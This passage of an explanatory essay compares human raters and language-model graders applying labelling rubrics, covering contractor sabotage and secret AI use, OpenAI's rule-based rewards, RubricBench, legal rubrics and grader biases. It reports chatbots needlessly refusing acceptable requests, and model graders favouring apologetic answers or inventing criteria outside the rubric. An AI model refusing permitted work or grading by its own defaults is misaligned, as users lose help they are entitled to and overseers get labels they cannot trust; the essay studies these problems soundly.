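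Workers also say that clarity affects how hard they try. In the same survey, 31.6% said that difficulty in understanding a task influences how much effort they put in, and 26.3% said it influences whether they start. More of them, 73.0%, said that a bonus increases their effort. These are self-reports, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether clearer instructions changed anyone's work. The answers suggest that unclear text and lack of motivation are hard to separate, since people may stop trying when the requester seems to have put little effort into the instructions.

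Some requesters set a minimum time for each task, but this doesn't make raters take more care. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often do something else until the time has passed.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) contains the most extreme account. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies said they either pay "zero attention" and choose at random, or purposely choose the worst output to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

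Choosing the worst answer on purpose takes some understanding of what makes an answer good, so this contractor might pass a comprehension check. Known-answer questions hidden among the real work would be more likely to catch them.

It is reasonable to doubt that sabotage has much effect if few raters do it. Suppose raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If 5% of them switched to choosing at random, the overall rate would fall to 78.5%. If that 5% always chose the worse answer, it would fall to 76%. But where a company collects only one label for each pair, there are no other labels to outvote a saboteur's.

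### Raters who use AI to do the work

For the same article, Cox spoke to three other contractors, all working on OpenAI projects, and obtained further internal documents. The contractors were anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. According to one document, projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Another forbids the people who review contractors' work from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation.

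Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said they see it "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This person had wanted "a little boost" and felt "no joy in the work". Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. Mercor said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

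These statements don't establish how many raters use AI. Even a small number would make comprehension harder to measure, because a rater who pastes the task into a chatbot may submit labels without reading the guidelines. If two raters use the same chatbot, they will probably agree more often, but their agreement will be weak evidence that either understands the rubric. A written test may measure the chatbot's understanding instead of the rater's. Written explanations have the same weakness, since a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for almost any choice.

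Raters may use AI for any of the reasons that make instructions hard to follow. The dismissed contractor seems to have lacked motivation, but another rater with 40 pages of guidelines and five minutes per task might use a chatbot to save time, and a third might ask one to explain confusing wording. Dismissing all three would leave their replacements with the same guidelines and time limit.

The document for reviewers tells them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. The signs they look for include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast completion, but a rater may also work fast because she knows the guidelines well or is trying to meet a time limit. Reviewers mustn't tell contractors why they suspect them of using AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide, but this also makes it harder for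 an honest rater to defend herself.

A short conversation about a few recent labels would be a fairer test. A rater who did the work herself should usually be able to explain her choices, and her explanations might also show that she had misunderstood a rule.

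## People and language models given the same rubric

Some contractors secretly paste their labelling tasks into a chatbot. A company can do the same thing openly by giving a language model the guidelines and recording its verdicts as labels. Whether this improves the labels depends partly on whether the model applies the rubric more faithfully than a person would. Testing this requires giving both the same guidelines and the same answers to grade, then comparing their labels with what the rubric's author intended. Several well-known studies changed other things as well as the grader, so their results can't be attributed to the grader alone.

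### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a 2024 method for training a chatbot to handle unsafe requests, use a language model as the grader. Earlier methods of this kind, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, gave the model broad principles like choosing the less harmful response. Mu and colleagues wanted rules as detailed as the ones a company would write for human raters. Their method has four steps:

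1. Researchers split the policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user".
2. They decide which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. If someone asks for malware, the ideal answer apologises briefly and refuses without judging the user.
3. A language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true.
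4. A program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the reward from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

In symbols,

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where φ is usually the probability that a statement is true and w is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt with chosen virtues and faults, so they knew the right order in advance. They then adjusted the weights to reduce, for each pair,

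max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose a plain refusal has a helpfulness reward of 1.0 and a refusal with a lecture has 1.4. If the rules add 1.4 to the first and subtract 0.4 from the second, the totals are 2.4 and 1.0. The plain refusal then leads by 1.4, so the value is zero.

Mu and colleagues observed that models were more accurate on single questions than when rating an answer against a whole policy, though they give no figures for the comparison. Similarly, in DeepMind's Sparrow work, people agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general. OpenAI's largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and its smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers measured accuracy on answers they had labelled for tuning the questions, so it could be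 lower on new answers.

### Why a better chatbot doesn't prove better reading

The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, while the one trained on raters' safety labels scored 91.7. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The chatbot trained on raters' labels gave no unsafe answers, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The one trained with rule-based rewards was safe 97.3% of the time and refused 3% of acceptable requests.

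The raters knew the policy well and had worked under similar instructions for several months. Even so, an earlier chatbot trained on their data refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a gap in the instructions. Raters were supposed to collect varied answers to each prompt, but the instructions didn't say how many of the acceptable requests needed an example of a needless refusal. Only a third had one, which was too few to teach the reward model that such refusals were bad. Raters could have followed the instructions perfectly and still produced this result. The researchers added refusals by hand, and the 91.7 comes from the corrected version.

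The formats also differed: raters scored whole answers from 1 to 7, while the language model judged one statement at a time. The raters' labels were used to train a reward model, which may not learn every rule behind them, whereas the language model's verdicts were used directly in training. A fair test of comprehension would give raters the same yes-or-no questions about the same answers. It might show that most of the benefit came from splitting up the policy, in which case human raters could benefit too.

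### Two people and a model with one checklist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *RubricBench*. They assembled 1,147 pairs of answers and had experts write a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. For a prompt about a walking tour for elderly people, the questions might cover rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user didn't mention them.

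The researchers gave 100 random pairs to two people with experience of evaluating language software, and to one of Google's Gemini models. In each condition, people and model had the same rubric. The table shows how often they chose the answer that the dataset's human labels favoured:

| Who applied the rubric | Rubric written by experts | Rubric written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
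| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People did better with both rubrics. With only 100 pairs, a gap of nine points is on the border of what chance could produce, and a gap of seven could easily be chance. The choice of pairs may also have put the model at a disadvantage. A pair could qualify if models had made at least two reasoning errors when judging it, or if the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. The researchers didn't look for pairs that had confused people.

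Results depended much more on who wrote the rubric than on who graded with it. People scored 31 points lower with Gemini's rubrics than with the experts', and Gemini scored 29 points lower. A company that lets a model write its rubrics may therefore get poor labels even from careful people.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven models on the full collection. The models chose the right answer 39% to 57% of the time without a rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% with the experts' rubrics. Without a rubric, two models scored about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they were probably following a default that favoured the worse answer. Their instructions had told them not to let length influence the result. Smith's students also gained little from a general warning, and much more from being told what the law did and didn't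 require.

### Where models go wrong

Models can write the wrong rule into a rubric. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required asking for the rate. A model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, which favoured an answer that had assumed 3%. On safety prompts, the models' rubrics often omitted any requirement to refuse, and graders using them chose correctly in only 25% to 39% of pairs, compared with at least 89% when they used the experts' rubrics.

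Between 54% and 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but a criterion that the experts left out may still be sensible. For example, some users would prefer a clearly labelled estimate at 3% to a question about the rate.

Models also misapplied rubrics that the experts had written. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The grader identified that answer B failed this requirement but still chose B because it explained the problem better. Nadia made much the same mistake when she let a good story outweigh a major error. In another case, both answers passed every check, and the grader added a criterion that wasn't in the rubric to choose between them. These examples don't show how often such failures occur, and the researchers didn't analyse the people's mistakes in the same way.

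More criteria seemed to help. One Gemini model chose correctly 75.4% of the time when given two of the experts' questions for each pair, and 85.3% when given eight. This is encouraging for slightly longer rubrics, but eight yes-or-no questions are much shorter than Nadia's 40 pages.

### The lawyers' rubrics in a model's hands

The legal study by Yang and colleagues gave lawyers and models the same tasks, documents and rubrics. All eight models they tested recovered the intended order of quality better by choosing between two answers than by scoring each with a rubric, as the lawyers had. The table gives the share of comparisons that favoured the higher-level version for the lawyers and three of the models:

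| Grader | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

With rubrics, all three models did worse than the lawyers. GPT-5.4's scores show that penalties were part of the reason. It gave excellent versions more points than intermediate ones for meeting criteria (10.3 against 9.4 on average), but it also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), which left totals of 7.3 and 7.5. Without penalties, its average scores put excellent versions above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. For the lawyers, removing penalties raised the figure only from 57% to 63%.

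GPT-5.4 and the lawyers therefore applied the same penalty rules quite differently. The excellent versions were longer, which left more room for invented facts or irrelevant material, and the model may have found real faults that the lawyers missed. It may also have penalised things that Harvey, the company that supplied the rubrics, would have accepted. Harvey's experts would have to check the individual deductions to settle this.

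Claude Opus 4.8's 89.0% also calls for caution, because an earlier Claude model wrote all the versions and only the lawyers took part in the follow-up test of how much length mattered. Yang and colleagues did try to predict each grader's choices from surface features such as word count, sentence length and number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.57 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the lawyers' choices followed surface features more closely than the larger model's but less closely than the smaller model's.

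### Defaults that belong to models

When guidelines don't cover a case, models use their own defaults. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models, including those from the same family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so these disagreements don't show that the models misread a shared rule, and more precise instructions might have reduced them. The paper cites earlier findings that models disagree less than people do on safety tasks. Models may disagree less because they are more careful, or only because similar training has given them similar defaults.

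Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, looked for specific defaults in 11 models, the newest from 2024. They began a copy of an answer with an apology and a claim that the chatbot couldn't respond, and left the rest unchanged. For example, a list of false claims about aircraft trails was just as harmful with the apology as without it. The models had to say which version was safer or declare a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by 97 percentage points, Command R favoured the original by 49, and Command R Plus almost always correctly declared a tie.

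The effect was smaller when the models compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Changing the order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for one model. Lengthening answers by rewording them, without changing their meaning, moved the results by less than 2.5 points, so length may matter less to safety graders than people often assume.

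The models that agreed best with human labels weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, a model that checks only for apologies will agree with people very often. It will fail on a set where unsafe answers also contain apologies. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced these errors but didn't remove them.

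### Testing a model as a replacement rater

A company that measures how often a model agrees with its raters must still decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual raters. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the model labels the same ones. The researchers then estimate the probability that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's, judged for instance by closeness to the majority. A statistical test that takes the model's lower cost into account determines whether it is a justified replacement.

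For example, suppose three raters and a model label 100 pairs. To compare the model with the first rater, we count how many of the other two raters each one agrees with on each pair. If the model agrees with at least as many as the first rater does on 85 pairs, its advantage probability against that rater is 0.85. To judge whether 0.85 is good, we compare it with the first rater's own figure, calculated the same way, because ties on easy pairs raise both figures. We then repeat this for the other two raters and average the results.

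Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. A company that picks the best of many combinations should test it again on new items, because some of its success may be luck. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a version for the more common case in which different people label different items. This version replaces one human label on each item with the model's and checks whether agreement in the mixed group is appreciably lower than among people alone. Models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

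Both tests treat the raters as the standard, so a shared misreading would distort the result. Suppose all three raters always choose the longer answer, but the rubric favours the shorter one on 20 of 100 pairs. A model that applied the rubric perfectly would contradict every rater on those 20 pairs and probably fail, while one that always chose the longer answer would pass. Calderon and colleagues also offer a variant that compares the model with a single expert. This comes much closer to measuring comprehension if the expert is the person who wrote the guidelines and the items include pairs where the rubric favours a different answer from the one raters would probably choose by default.

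### Handing over the rubric

Part of the case for using a model is that it doesn't get tired or rushed. A rater with three minutes per task may not look up a definition on page 31, but a program can include that definition in the model's prompt every time. The program can also ask about one rule at a time without tiring anyone. DeepMind had to divide Sparrow's rules among several raters, whereas OpenAI's grader judged more than a dozen statements about each answer. Calderon and colleagues list misinterpreting guidelines, along with fatigue, among the human problems that models avoid, but the grader that chose incomplete code because of its explanation is a clear counterexample to the claim about guidelines. None of these comparisons tested a document close to 40 pages long, and Mu and colleagues' observation about whole policies suggests that models have trouble with long rubrics too.

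A rubric is easier to change when a model does the labelling. OpenAI's researchers reviewed samples of raters' work every week and sent out clarifications, but labels made under the old instructions could still need replacing. If Nadia's rubric author decides that a misspelled name in a bedtime story isn't a major error, she can edit one question and have a model regrade every old pair overnight. That speed also makes a badly worded question more dangerous, because it affects every label at once, whereas one of several hundred human raters would probably have asked what it meant.

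A company can also test a model more thoroughly than a person. It can submit the leap-year pair hundreds of times, changing the order of the answers and making the story longer, shorter or leaving it out, to see when the verdict changes. Nadia would soon notice that she was being tested. However, these tests find only the defaults that somebody thought to look for. Asking one model for five verdicts also can't replace asking five people, because the model is likely to make the same mistake each time.

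A model grader still depends on people who know the correct verdicts. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand so they could correct their grader's questions. If the people who label such a set misunderstand the policy, they will tune the model to repeat their mistakes, and its high accuracy on that set will seem to confirm their labels. Using a model therefore means that fewer people must understand the rubric, but each of their mistakes affects far more labels.

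Models are least suited to questions that the guidelines deliberately leave to the rater. OpenAI kept human preference labels for helpfulness, and Mu and colleagues expected qualities such as good essay writing to be hard to split into rules. A model could choose between the two pieces of advice for the woman with the dying father, but unless the guidelines' author had decided which was better, its label would reflect a preference it had acquired in training. A company that wanted to know what people think would still need human raters.
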